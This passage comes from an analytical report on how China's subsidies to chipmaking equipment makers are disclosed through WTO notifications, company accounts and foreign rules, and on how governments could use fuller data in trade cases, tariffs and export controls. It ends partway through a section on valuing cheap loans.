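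These facts make it hard to call the Big Fund private. Whether each purchase was a subsidy still depends on its price and terms. China could report the fund without conceding that its purchases were subsidies, and a report with yearly totals and investment terms would let other countries judge for themselves.

Despite this omission, much about the Big Fund is already public. Newspapers have reported its size and main shareholders, and some of the companies it invests in announce the deals. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, records the fund's third-phase investment in Piotech's subsidiary, based on news reports of the company's announcement. The database classes the deal as state aid, although the announcement alone does not show whether a private investor would have accepted the same terms.

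#### What other countries can do about a missing report

The agreement sets no fine for failing to report a subsidy. Under Article 25.8, any member can ask another in writing about a subsidy, or why it did not report one. The other member must answer "as quickly as possible and in a comprehensive manner", but the agreement sets no deadline. The U.S. Department of Commerce complains that many questions get no answer, or get one only years later.

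Under Article 25.10, a member can also report another member's subsidy. It must first raise the omission with that member. If that member still does not report the subsidy promptly, the first may bring it to the WTO's subsidies committee, which is called counter-notification. The United States did this in 2011 with a list of about 200 Chinese programmes. Xiang and colleagues think the threat of public embarrassment discourages deliberate omissions, especially by a large country under close scrutiny. The Big Fund is a strong counterexample, because other countries have complained about it for years and China has not changed its position.

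When China joined the WTO in 2001, it also agreed to publish its trade-related measures, including subsidies, in one official journal, to translate them, and to supply them on request through an enquiry office. In 2020 the United States asked that office for measures on semiconductors. China refused, and according to the Commerce Department it had no valid reason.

The United States has tried since 2011 to set deadlines for answers under Article 25.8. Its early proposals would have made the deadlines mandatory. In 2019 it instead proposed voluntary targets of 60 days for a first answer and 30 days for follow-up questions. By October 2023 only China, India and Russia still objected, but the committee decides by consensus, so those three could block the proposal. In 2024 the United States lengthened the targets to 90 and 60 days.

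China's public position is more favourable to disclosure. In June 2026 its vice commerce minister, Li Chenggang, told a WTO meeting in Paris that China supports talks on limiting harmful subsidies and making policy more transparent, according to Reuters' *China backs talks on fair competition, subsidies, vice commerce minister says*. The next day, the commerce ministry rejected an OECD report on industrial subsidies. Xinhua's *China says OECD report findings on industrial subsidies one-sided, arbitrary* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson saying that China already meets its transparency obligations. China's support for talks may therefore not mean that it will report anything new.

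The committee's recent meetings have changed little. In April 2026 the EU complained about the "scale and opacity" of Chinese state support (Kanth, *WTO*, 2026). China answered that the committee was the wrong place to discuss overcapacity and that its manufacturers owe their success to innovation and scale. It also argued that its manufacturing sector is too large for any government to sustain through subsidies. That may be true of manufacturing as a whole, but the argument doesn't apply to an industry as small as chipmaking equipment.

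Many other countries also have poor records of disclosing subsidies. In October 2026 the chair of the WTO's subsidies committee expressed serious concern about members' persistently low compliance, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). Many poorer countries have never reported their subsidies. According to Xiang and colleagues, the United States left more mandatory questions unanswered in 2023 than any other major economy, and Beijing can easily cite this in response to American criticism.

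The main chip-producing economies have also set up their own reporting process, in which governments and industry associations notify each other of support programmes through the World Semiconductor Council and a related meeting of officials. In 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which helped create the process, called the resulting gains in transparency "modest but insufficient".

### What Chinese company accounts show

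Company accounts are much more useful than WTO notifications for studying a single equipment maker, because a notification gives the budget of a national programme rather than the amount one company received. American tariff investigators need the company figure and use accounts for the same reason, as Xiang and colleagues point out.

China's Accounting Standard No. 16, which governs state grants, defines a grant as money or other assets that a company gets from the government without giving anything in return. A company must separate grants for long-lived assets, such as a laboratory, from grants that cover expenses or lost income. It usually spreads an asset grant over the asset's life and keeps the remainder on its balance sheet as deferred income.

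NAURA's accounts therefore give separate figures for the grants it received in cash, those it counted as income and those it had yet to count. The stock-market regulator also requires companies to identify one-off gains, including one-off grants, so that investors can see what a company would earn without them.

Standard No. 16 excludes several kinds of support. Income-tax reductions fall under a different standard. Money that the state invests in return for shares does not count as a grant, whatever price the state pays. Nor does a payment for machines, even if a state-owned fab pays too much for them. An analyst has to look for these kinds of support elsewhere in the accounts, which often record the transaction without showing the subsidy in it.

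| Kind of support | What a listed company's accounts show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Amounts received and recognised | Often the purpose and the paying authority |
| Tax breaks | Savings from lower rates and research deductions | Which tax refunds any company would have received |
| Loans from state banks | Amounts owed and sometimes interest rates | What a lender without state ties would have charged |
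| State share purchases | Large shareholders and money raised from new shares | Whether a private investor would have paid the same price |
| Sales to state-backed fabs | Sales to companies with the same owner | Whether the fab would have bought the machines anyway |

NAURA discloses the interest rates on its long-term loans, an unusual level of detail, but no accounting rule requires it to estimate what the market rate would have been.

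Disclosure can also be slow, because annual accounts appear months after the end of the year. The Shenzhen stock exchange, where NAURA's shares trade, requires an immediate announcement only for large grants. For grants that cover expenses, the threshold is 10 percent of the previous year's net profit. NAURA's threshold is now about 0.55 billion yuan, more than twice the total of the one-off grants it reported in 2025. Firms with low profits have lower thresholds, so they announce individual grants more often.

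Listed companies have good reason to follow these rules. Under China's securities law, a company that fails to disclose required information faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan, or up to 10 million if its report is false or misleading. Its managers can face fines too. These sums are small for NAURA, but investors can also sue, and an auditor must sign the annual accounts. The grant totals are therefore probably reliable, though the accounts contain little information about what the money achieved.

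### What companies may keep secret

New rules on withholding information took effect in China on 1 July 2025. The China Securities Regulatory Commission, the stock-market regulator, wrote them to make companies' practices more consistent. The rules distinguish state secrets from commercial secrets.

A listed company must not publish a state secret in any form. It may withhold commercial secrets about its core technology if publication could invite unfair competition. It may also withhold commercial secrets about its own business, customers or suppliers if publication could seriously harm them or expose their secrets. In a regular report, the company can replace a name with a code, give only a summary or leave out the key details. If the information leaks or the reason for secrecy ends, the company must publish what it withheld.

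Companies must keep a record of each omission for at least ten years and send these records to the regulator and the stock exchange within ten days of each regular report. This lets Chinese officials, but not the public, see how much a company withholds.

Equipment makers could use both exemptions. A grant to develop a lithography component might come from a classified research programme, and even an unclassified grant's title could reveal to competitors what the company is working on. American export controls give companies another reason to withhold information, because naming their customers or foreign parts suppliers may lead to new restrictions on those firms.

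Companies can use the exemptions to hide a grant's purpose more easily than its existence, because the money still enters their cash and profit, and leaving it out of the totals would make the accounts false. The exemptions should therefore remove little data from a study of total grants to each listed company. They could remove much of the data needed to link grants to particular machines, especially in lithography, where the work is most sensitive.

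### European and American rules

The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation has applied since July 2023. It lets the European Commission investigate companies that may have an unfair advantage in Europe because of support from a government outside the EU. It also requires companies to report foreign support in two situations:

- **Acquisitions.** A buyer must report if the European company it wants has annual sales of at least €500 million in the EU and the companies involved received more than €50 million from non-EU governments over the previous three years.
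- **Public contracts.** A bidder must report if the contract is worth at least €250 million and the bidder received at least €4 million from any one non-EU country over the same period.

Under the reporting duty, companies must count all "financial contributions", not just subsidies. These include ordinary sales to a government and loans at market rates. A large filing by a Chinese equipment maker could therefore contain much of what the WTO notifications omit, such as state share purchases and loans from state banks.

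Such a filing is unlikely, though. Chinese equipment makers sell mainly to Chinese fabs and have little reason to bid for European public contracts, and few acquisitions in their industry would reach the sales threshold. Aixtron, the German equipment maker that a Chinese investor tried to buy in 2016, had total sales of only about €200 million a year, so the regulation would not have required a report on that deal. The Commission can still ask for a report on a deal below the thresholds if it suspects a problem. It also leaves business secrets out of the decisions it publishes.

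The Commission can also investigate on its own initiative. In 2024 it raided the European offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over could break Chinese law, but the EU's courts refused to suspend the order. A chipmaking equipment company with a significant European business could face the same conflict between European disclosure duties and Chinese secrecy rules.

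A 2022 law also requires US antitrust authorities to collect information on subsidies from "foreign entities of concern", a category that includes the Chinese government, when they review mergers. The authorities added a question about these subsidies to the new merger form that came into use in February 2025. It covered the two years before each filing. A federal court in Texas struck down the form in February 2026, after business groups argued that it was too burdensome. The ruling left the 2022 law in place.

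Even while that form was in use, it was a poor way to disclose subsidies. Federal law keeps merger filings confidential, so only officials could read the answers. Few Chinese equipment makers would have had to answer the question anyway, because US screening of foreign investment already makes it very hard for them to buy an American technology company.

#### ACM Research

American securities law requires more disclosure, but only from the rare equipment maker with shares listed in the United States. One example is ACM Research, a California company listed on Nasdaq that develops and builds most of its wafer-cleaning machines through a subsidiary in Shanghai. Since 2022, American accounting rules have required companies to describe the nature of significant government assistance, its main conditions and its effect on their accounts.

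ACM's annual reports link grants to specific technologies. They list a 2008 grant for a polishing method that puts little stress on the wafer, a 2014 grant for copper plating and grants from 2020 for new cleaning techniques. According to the reports, Chinese authorities pay most of the cost of these projects, and ACM's subsidiary must contribute some of the money. An analyst can use this information to check whether a product reached the market after the state paid for its development.

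ACM's Shanghai subsidiary has also traded on a Chinese stock exchange since 2021, so the same business reports under both systems. Comparing the two sets of reports is a useful way to check how much Chinese accounts leave out. But ACM is a poor guide to the rest of the industry, because a company that sought American investors may differ from one that relied on the state from the beginning.

### Two companies that publish almost nothing

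SMEE and SiCarrier are among China's most important equipment makers, and neither has to publish accounts. Chinese companies must file an annual report with a public business registry, which lists their shareholders and registered capital. But an unlisted company can choose whether to make its revenue, profit and tax payments public. The report does not have to include a list of state grants.

| Information | NAURA | SMEE and SiCarrier |
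|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Public | Public, but not always the people in control |
| Money raised from new shares | Public | Partly visible through registered capital |
| Grants | Public | Not public |
| Tax breaks | Public | Not public |
| Bank loans | Public | Not public |
| Research spending | Public | Not public |

Registered capital is a rough guide to state investment. If a state fund pays 500 million yuan for shares with a face value of 100 million, the company's registered capital rises by only 100 million. The other 400 million goes into a reserve that appears in the accounts but not in the registry. A researcher who adds up registered capital could therefore miss most of the money.

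Shareholders sometimes reveal a little more. Zhangjiang Hi-Tech, a listed property company in Shanghai, owns about a tenth of SMEE and has to report on its investments. These reports help to value SMEE's shares, but they do not reveal its grants or loans.

SiCarrier is harder to study because the public record does not distinguish any support it gets from the Shenzhen city government from any it gets from Huawei. Press reports trace its ownership to a city investment company, although the industry regards it as closely tied to Huawei. A list of shareholders would not show whether Huawei supports it through contracts, staff or shared research. Support from the city could be a subsidy, while support from Huawei would be private money unless the state had paid for it.

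A company that wants to list on a stock market in China must publish a prospectus with three years of audited accounts, including grants and tax breaks. SMEE began preparing for a listing in 2017. Until SMEE and SiCarrier list, published subsidy figures will cover makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines much better than companies working on lithography, where China is furthest behind.

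### Whether foreign scrutiny has reduced disclosure

Disclosure could make China's subsidies harder to track if publicity leads Beijing to hide them. The clearest sign of this risk is what happened to Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, official public references to the plan disappeared after the United States opened a trade investigation in 2017, but the policies themselves continued.

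The U.S. Department of Commerce reports that China often grants subsidies through lower-level official documents that it rarely notifies to the WTO and sometimes does not publish. The chip association describes growing use of internal guidance to replace foreign products, including a 2022 order to state-owned companies to replace American software by 2027. This is evidence of secrecy about industrial policy in general, but it does not show that China stopped publishing such information because foreigners were reading it.

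The apparent drop in the number of notified programmes is also not good evidence that China now reports less, because the counts don't share a common method. The Commerce Department counted about 500 programmes in the 2019 notification and just over 150 in the 2023 one. Xiang and colleagues count 446 programmes active in 2022, even though they merged duplicates and extensions, which should if anything have made their count lower than the department's. The department may have counted groups of programmes in 2023 and single programmes in 2019.

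Company accounts now give less detail about individual grants. The regulator revised its reporting template in 2023, and companies now list grants by broad type in the standard tables. Before then, annual reports often listed them project by project, with names that identified the machine or component. Some companies still give these details voluntarily. The revision applied to every listed company in China, so foreign interest in chip subsidies is unlikely to have been the main reason for it.

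Old documents are also disappearing from the internet. Xiang and colleagues found the original text for every central programme but for only a little over a third of local ones. They think some local documents never went online and the links to others no longer work. The cause could be neglect as easily as censorship.

Foreign pressure has also led China to disclose more. China began including local programmes in its regular notifications after the EU asked it to. Its 2016 notification included many local subsidies that the United States had already challenged, although most had ended by then. Pressure therefore seems to work best on programmes that foreigners have already found or that Beijing does not mind giving up, and it has not led China to report the Big Fund.

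## What fuller disclosure could lead to

Disclosing a subsidy does not take it away, so disclosure could slow a Chinese equipment maker only if governments acted on the information. They could use it to bring a WTO case, set tariffs, bargain with Beijing or choose targets for export controls. Tariffs do little to companies that sell mainly in China, and China could block an American victory at the WTO by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case. Choosing targets for export controls is the most practical use because it requires neither a court ruling nor China's consent.

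### A challenge at the WTO

The WTO's subsidies agreement treats a subsidy more or less strictly depending on its conditions.

| Kind of subsidy | What the complaining country must prove | What the losing country must do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if the company exports | That the subsidy and the condition exist | Withdraw it without delay |
| Paid only if the company uses domestic goods | That the subsidy and the condition exist | Withdraw it without delay |
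| Open only to certain companies or industries | That the subsidy exists, is restricted in this way and harms the complaining country | Withdraw it or remove the harm |
| Open to the whole economy | No case is possible under this agreement | Nothing |

Most of the known support for Chinese equipment makers is legal unless another country proves harm. It would be fairly easy to show that the support goes only to certain industries. In *Subsidizing Technology Competition*, Zhou and Fang (2021) point out that China's plans name the favoured industries and that only companies in those industries can get money from the state investment funds. They think the 15 percent tax rate for high-tech companies is also limited to certain industries, because a company must do research in a listed priority field to get it.

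Harm is harder to prove. A subsidy can cause harm by displacing imports in the country that pays it, so the United States could argue that subsidies helped NAURA take Chinese customers from Applied Materials and Lam Research. China would reply that American export controls drove those customers away. It could cite CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, which argues that the controls greatly sped up Chinese efforts to replace American machines. A complaint would be stronger for mature-node machines that foreign firms are still allowed to sell to Chinese fabs.

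A subsidy that rewarded fabs for buying Chinese machines would be easier to challenge, because nobody would have to prove harm. Triolo describes unwritten guidance that domestic machines should make up half of the equipment in new capacity. The guidance alone is not a subsidy, but the WTO agreement would prohibit a grant made on condition that a fab followed it. Fuller disclosure would be especially useful for identifying such grants, since company accounts show the size of a grant more often than its conditions.

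China also promised, when it joined the WTO, that its state-owned companies would buy on purely commercial grounds and let foreign suppliers compete. Zhou and Fang note that no country had ever used this promise in a case. The promise could cover much of the equipment market. State-owned firms accounted for about $26.2 billion of the more than $38 billion of foreign equipment that Chinese firms bought in 2024, according to a congressional report covered in California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*. Such a case would need evidence about how fabs choose their machines, which subsidy disclosure alone would not provide.

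#### Why state share purchases are hard to attack

A share purchase can be a subsidy if the buyer is a government or a "public body". In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. The company must also hold or exercise governmental authority. Critics say this ruling lets China pass subsidies through state-owned companies.

Zhou and Fang think the critics exaggerate the problem. In the same 2011 case, the Appellate Body accepted that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies. It relied on their ownership, on laws that require banks to consider government policy, and on official influence over their management. In 2019 it added that once an entity counts as a public body, a complaining country does not have to show that the government controlled each transaction. The Big Fund would probably count as a public body too.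 The shareholders of its first phase included the finance ministry, an arm of the China Development Bank and Beijing E-Town, the investor that bought Mattson.

The price of the shares is a bigger obstacle. A purchase is a subsidy only if the company got better terms than the market would have offered on the day of the deal, however well or badly the investment did later. If a state fund pays 450 million yuan for new shares that a private investor would have valued at 400 million, the subsidy is only the 50 million yuan difference. A full list of the Big Fund's purchases would therefore not be enough to win a case. The complaining country would also need the terms of each deal and evidence of what other investors would have paid.

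The United States could argue that state money distorts the prices private investors pay in China. Zhou and Fang expect this to be difficult to prove for chips, because private firms play a large part in the industry. But China's terms of entry to the WTO let other countries measure a subsidy against conditions outside China if there are "special difficulties" in using Chinese ones. Zhou and Fang think this would make a case considerably easier, though no country had tested the clause when they wrote.

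#### The 2004 complaint about chip taxes

The first WTO case against China concerned chips, and the United States got what it wanted without a ruling. China charged a 17 percent value-added tax on chips but refunded most of it to domestic producers, who effectively paid about 3 percent. It also gave refunds for chips that Chinese firms designed in China and had made abroad.

The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative requested formal talks on 18 March 2004, according to its *WTO Dispute Settlement Proceeding Regarding China-Value-Added Tax on Integrated Circuits* (2004). The two governments settled in July. Silicon Semiconductor, a trade magazine, reported that China would immediately stop approving new products for refunds and would end refunds to existing recipients by 1 April 2005. In October 2005 both governments told the WTO that China had done so.

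The United States based its case on the WTO agreements on goods and services and China's terms of entry, according to a summary of WTO cases by the Cato Institute, a Washington research organisation. It did not use the subsidies agreement. Its central complaint was that China taxed foreign chips more heavily than its own. Washington could therefore rely on the tax rules as evidence and did not have to identify a public body, calculate a benefit or prove that American firms had lost sales.

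Zhou and Fang cite the case as a sign that the WTO can restrain China's support for high technology. The case did end the refunds, but a similar one might not slow an equipment maker. A grant to NAURA or a purchase of its shares does not tax foreign machines, so the argument that worked in 2004 would not apply. China also found other ways to support its chip industry, including the Big Fund, which began nine years after the refunds stopped.

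A 2007 complaint did use the subsidies agreement. It concerned tax breaks for companies that bought domestic goods or met export targets, and China agreed that November to end them by the start of 2008. In both cases the United States could point to an explicit condition that favoured Chinese goods or exports. Most of the known support for equipment makers has no such condition.

#### What a ruling is worth without appeals

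In 2004 China had reason to fear a binding ruling. It would have much less reason to fear one from an American complaint today, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, when American vetoes on new judges left it with too few members. A losing country can still appeal, and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending. The law professor Anatole Boute, quoted in pv magazine's *WTO finds US clean energy tax credits violate trade rules* (2026), calls this appealing "into the void".

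On 30 January 2026 a WTO panel ruled in China's favour that American tax credits with a bonus for domestic content were prohibited subsidies. The United States appealed on 24 February to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that on the same day the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to appoint new judges. China could likewise appeal a ruling against the Big Fund. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, argues that the American case exposes a contradiction in the position of countries that demand stricter rules for others' subsidies.

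The European Union and Japan have a better route because they and China belong to a group of WTO members that have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration. An EU complaint about Chinese court orders in patent disputes ended in an arbitration award, according to the law firm Dacheng. Both the EU and Japan have equipment makers to defend, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

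Even a binding ruling would come late, because WTO remedies generally apply only to the future. China would have to end or change the subsidy, but an equipment maker would normally keep the money it had already received. If that money had paid for a successful new machine, the company would keep that advantage too.

### Countervailing duties and other tariffs

A country can impose a countervailing duty without first winning a WTO case. It must find that subsidised imports harm a domestic industry, and the duty may not exceed the subsidy. In simplified form, American investigators divide the benefit a company received by its sales:

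duty rate = subsidy benefit for the year ÷ sales for the year

NAURA's cash grants, tax refunds and income-tax savings came to about 2.4 billion yuan in 2025, a subsidy rate of about 6 percent on sales of 39.35 billion. If a lender without state ties would have charged 3 percentage points more on NAURA's long-term loans, the loans would add up to 0.43 billion yuan of benefit and raise the rate to about 7 percent. A real investigation would differ in detail, for example by spreading large grants over several years and leaving out ordinary tax refunds.

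A duty of this size would hardly affect NAURA, because Chinese equipment makers sell mainly to Chinese fabs. If NAURA made 1 percent of its sales in the United States, a 7 percent duty on those sales would come to about 28 million yuan, or 0.35 percent of its research budget, and American importers would initially pay the duty. Even if NAURA lost all those sales, its revenue would fall by only 1 percent.

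American equipment makers also have little reason to ask for a duty. They would have to show that Chinese machines harm them in the American market, where few fabs buy such machines, and they would risk retaliation in China, where they still sell a lot. Duties could become more useful if Chinese firms began to export on a large scale, because they could keep Chinese machines out of leading foreign fabs, whose engineers' feedback would help the Chinese firms improve them.

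Duties also carry a legal risk. In January 2022, a WTO decision let China seek permission to retaliate against American goods in a long dispute over countervailing duties. USTR called the decision "deeply disappointing" and blamed the Appellate Body's interpretations, according to Taipei Times. Better subsidy data could reduce this risk by giving investigators firmer evidence.

#### The Section 301 case on mature-node chips

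Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR impose tariffs on a country if it finds that the country's practices are unreasonable and burden American commerce. In December 2024 USTR opened a case on China's chip industry, focusing on mature-node chips. China's share of world capacity for these chips rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025). The association also cited a Commerce Department estimate that Chinese fabs charge about 10 percent less for finished wafers than fabs elsewhere. But it urged USTR to move carefully and coordinate with allies, because tariffs could accidentally harm American chip companies.

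USTR ruled against China on 23 December 2025. Its *Notice of Action* (2025) sets a new tariff on Chinese chips, wafers and some materials, on top of an existing 50 percent tariff. The new rate is 0 percent, so the case has cost importers nothing extra so far. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. The law firm Sheppard Mullin suggests in *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* that leaving the rate open lets President Trump adjust it to the state of the trade truce with China.

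USTR reached its decision without a full account of the subsidies. Its notice cites more than 100 Chinese plans for the chip industry, with over 170 numerical targets, but does not give the amount of support any company received. Washington did not need fuller disclosure to act, though it might have made the case more convincing to allies.

The chip tariff does not apply to chipmaking equipment. It could hurt equipment makers indirectly if Chinese fabs lost American orders and bought fewer machines. But many Chinese chips enter the United States inside finished products, which this tariff does not cover. And NAURA's revenue grew 31 percent in 2025, when Chinese chips already faced the 50 percent tariff.

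A broader tariff might cover the machines. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs on goods from 14 economies that it accuses of keeping too much manufacturing capacity. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) explains that many Chinese goods would face a combined rate of up to 20 percent, including an existing tariff over forced labour. Some products would get a lower rate or an exemption. If talks with China fail, the rate could reach 40 percent on all Chinese goods. USTR is taking comments until 5 January 2027. Few American fabs buy the Chinese machines, so a tariff on them would have little effect on their makers, whatever the rate.

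### Easing export controls in return for lower subsidies

CSET's 2021 report suggested that the United States and its allies could consider easing export controls if China cut its subsidies for equipment makers. A year earlier, Khan and Flynn had proposed using export controls to respond to Chinese subsidies. The two ideas are compatible, because allies need controls in place before they can offer to ease them.

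The effect of such a bargain would depend on which controls the allies eased.

| Controls eased | Effect on Chinese equipment makers | Effect on Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|
| On finished machines | They lose sales and trials to foreign rivals, but can examine more foreign machines | They can quickly make more and better chips |
| On components | They can build better machines sooner | They benefit later, from better Chinese machines |

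Easing the controls on components would undo much of what the subsidy cut was meant to achieve. Easing them on finished machines might slow Chinese equipment makers further, since fabs would have less reason to buy from them. But it would also help China make the advanced chips that the controls are supposed to deny it, which is a lot to give up for slower progress in Chinese equipment. Easing the controls on machines for mature-node chips would do less harm, but foreign firms can already sell many of those to China.

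#### Checking that China kept its side

Both sides would first have to agree on what counts as a subsidy and how much China was paying before the deal. Outsiders could then check listed companies' grants and tax breaks in their annual accounts. They could not do this for SMEE or SiCarrier unless China gave them access to those companies' accounts.

China could also replace a subsidy with one that is harder to see, so an agreement that covered only grants would be almost as easy to evade as to verify. NAURA, for example, received 0.60 billion yuan in cash grants in 2025. If those grants stopped and state-backed fabs accounted for half of NAURA's sales, the fabs could make up the whole loss by paying about 3 percent more for its machines. To detect this, inspectors would need the contracts and a fair estimate of what the machines were worth.

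Timing is another problem, because annual accounts appear only months after the money has arrived. The allies could issue export licences for one year at a time and renew them after checking the accounts. If China cheated, they could stop further sales, but the machines already delivered would stay in Chinese fabs. The allies would still have some leverage, since complex machines need foreign parts and servicing.

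#### Whether either side would agree

China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment long before the current export controls. CSIS traces the goal to at least a 2006 plan, and NAURA's large subsidies began before the Biden administration's controls. The controls have since given Beijing another reason to subsidize the industry, because domestic machines protect its fabs against the loss of foreign machines. A promise to ease the controls would mean little to China if the next American president could withdraw it.

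Beijing might agree to cut cash grants because they are small, equalling only about 1.5 percent of NAURA's revenue in 2025. For the same reason, cutting them would do little to slow China's equipment makers. Beijing would be much more reluctant to cut support for lithography, where companies have fewer sales to fund their work and where the allies would gain most from a cut.

American politics has also moved away from the idea of a bargain over subsidies. Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) reports that a congressional committee called for much broader equipment controls. CSIS researchers, quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2024), advise the allies to focus less on changing China's goals and more on making them "as expensive and complicated as possible" to achieve. On that view, a subsidy bargain would be a mistake because it tries to change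 the goals.

A trade of lower tariffs for lower subsidies is more plausible, because the allies could keep their export controls. USTR has kept this option open by leaving its chip tariff undecided and threatening a 40 percent rate. But the 2020 trade deal between the United States and China is a discouraging precedent. Zhou and Fang point out that it did not address China's industrial subsidies, even after two years of tariff war. A tariff deal would also be just as hard to verify.

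### Choosing targets for controls and support

Governments could use subsidy data to decide which companies or products to restrict, though they hardly need it to find the largest companies. In a 2025 analysis, CSET expects further state support for the industry and thinks consolidation may strengthen NAURA, AMEC, Piotech and SMEE, all of which are already well known.

The data would be more useful for finding small suppliers. The Big Fund's stake in Nantong Crystal, for example, suggests that Beijing regards the quartz for lithography masks as a weak point. Export control officials could find out which foreign machines and raw materials the company depends on, then check whether Chinese firms can supply substitutes. Restricting something the company could not replace might slow it more than losing a grant would. Project-level grant data, like ACM Research's, could provide similar clues about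 components for etching or cleaning machines.

Such clues can mislead officials about what a company can do, because a subsidy only shows what the state wants. A firm may receive a lot of support because its machine does not work. Restricting that firm would reduce foreign suppliers' sales without slowing China much. Officials would need to combine subsidy data with technical evidence, such as whether a fab has reordered the machine after testing it.

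The data would also matter less if governments stopped targeting individual companies. California Insider reports that the congressional committee Caixin describes wants controls on China as a whole. Under such controls, officials would no longer need to know which company received a grant, but they could still use the grant data to decide which components to control.

Disclosure would mostly help investors comply with investment bans. If a start-up's grant for developing an etching machine were disclosed, an American fund could tell that the start-up is off limits. This would prevent some mistakes, but it would hardly reduce the start-up's funding, because Americans now invest so little in China.

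Allied governments could also use the data to set support for their own equipment makers. This could help foreign firms stay ahead, though it would not slow Chinese companies directly, and CSET recommended public investment in research and training for this reason. Matching China's rate of support would be wasteful, because ASML and Applied Materials can fund research from much larger businesses than NAURA's. Governments would do better to support types of machine where subsidised Chinese firms are taking sales that foreign companies need to fund their next products.

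### Ways to compel disclosure

The WTO has no penalty for failing to report a subsidy. In January 2020 the trade ministers of the United States, the EU and Japan proposed one. Under their plan, another country could report the unreported subsidy. If the government that paid it did not then provide the required information by a deadline, the subsidy would become prohibited.

If the proposal applied to the Big Fund, the United States would not have to prove harm. China could still argue that the fund's share purchases were not subsidies because the fund had paid market prices. The proposal also needs China's consent, because WTO members change their rules by consensus.

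Zhou and Fang suggest a plan that might be easier for China to accept. Every WTO member would draw up a schedule of its industrial subsidies, much as members already do for their tariff commitments. It would list the industries, the purpose and size of the support, any upper limit and a date for phasing it out. The United States and Europe would have to list their chip subsidies too, so Beijing could not easily call the plan an attack on China. But a schedule would reveal little about equipment makers if it gave only one total for the whole chip industry.

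Governments can also apply pressure without the WTO. In a countervailing duty case, American investigators may assume unfavourable facts if a company or government withholds information, which usually means a higher duty. This is less effective against Chinese equipment makers because they do not depend on exports.

Export licences would give the allies more influence over Chinese equipment makers. The Japanese government could require a company to disclose its state support before it could buy certain components. Aishengna's lithography machines still need many Japanese parts, so it would have a strong reason to comply. However, Beijing could forbid the disclosure, and a company that expects to be refused a licence anyway has no reason to disclose its support.

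### When pressure leads to concealment

China could respond to pressure by hiding its subsidies, much as it stopped mentioning Made in China 2025 without abandoning the policies. Hiding them would slow the industry only if the hidden forms of support were less effective than the open ones. If the state replaced grants with higher prices for finished machines, the money would go to companies that already have customers, and a lithography start-up with nothing to sell would get none. But if secretive local funds bought shares in the start-up instead, it might lose nothing.

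Incomplete data would still be useful, because some purposes require only evidence that a subsidy exists. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes two standard ways to study the subsidies. Researchers can collect policy announcements, which show the types of support but not the total, or they can add up the figures in public companies' accounts, which leave out the rest of the industry. Both methods can establish that a subsidy exists.

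| Use | What the data must establish | Whether partial data can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| WTO case | The terms of one subsidy and, in most cases, the harm it does | Yes, if they cover that subsidy well |
| Countervailing duty | The support one exporter received | Yes, because investigators may fill gaps |
| Choice of targets | Which companies and technologies the state favours | Yes, together with technical evidence |
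| Bargain over subsidies | That total support has fallen | No |

A bargain is the exception because a fall in visible support may just mean the state has changed how it pays. NAURA's cash grants fell by three quarters in 2025, while its long-term bank loans more than doubled. This would have counted as a large subsidy cut under an agreement that covered only grants.

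## How to count the subsidies

A full count of the subsidies has to include grants, tax breaks, cheap loans, state share purchases, and cheap land and inputs. It also has to include the benefit to equipment makers when the state subsidises the fabs that buy their machines. In each case, the subsidy is the advantage over what the market would have given. That is easy to work out for a grant, but for loans and share purchases it depends on the terms a private lender or investor would have asked for, which nobody can observe. Different assumptions about those terms can make the total several times larger or smaller. The best-known counts also leave out Chinese equipment makers, or cover them only as part of the whole economy.

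### Grants and tax breaks

A grant is worth its full amount, because the company gives nothing in return. The main difficulty is timing, because the cash a company receives and the grants it counts as income can move in opposite directions, as NAURA's did in 2025. A study should use the same measure for every company. Cash better shows when the state paid, and a three-year average would smooth the swings.

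Grants alone are a poor guide to which industries Beijing favours. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal*, a survey of Chinese state support, finds that listed companies in the industries named in Made in China 2025 have received about as much as other listed companies in recent years. More than 98 percent of companies listed in mainland China received some subsidy in 2020.

For tax breaks, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts what companies save, not what governments report giving up. It explains this method in *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025). Two formulas cover the main breaks:

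saving from a lower rate = profit × (standard rate − rate paid)

saving from an extra deduction = extra amount deducted × rate paid

Suppose a company makes a profit of 1 billion yuan, deducts an extra 400 million for research and pays tax at 15 percent instead of 25. The lower rate saves it 100 million and the deduction saves 60 million, for a total of 160 million. A researcher who valued the deduction at the standard 25 percent rate would overstate the total at 200 million, because the company saves only 0.15 yuan in tax for each extra yuan it deducts.

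Chinese chip firms can deduct up to 120 percent of their research spending, according to the French think tank Institut Montaigne. China also waives import duties on critical equipment and components that it cannot yet make. The waiver lowers a Chinese equipment maker's costs when it imports parts, but it can also hurt the company by making competing foreign machines cheaper.

An income-tax break is worth little to a company without profits. A lithography start-up may therefore get almost all its support as grants and share purchases, even if an established etching company gets much of its support through tax breaks.

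### Cheap loans

The subsidy in a loan is the interest the company saves:

subsidy per year = amount of the loan × (market rate − rate paid)

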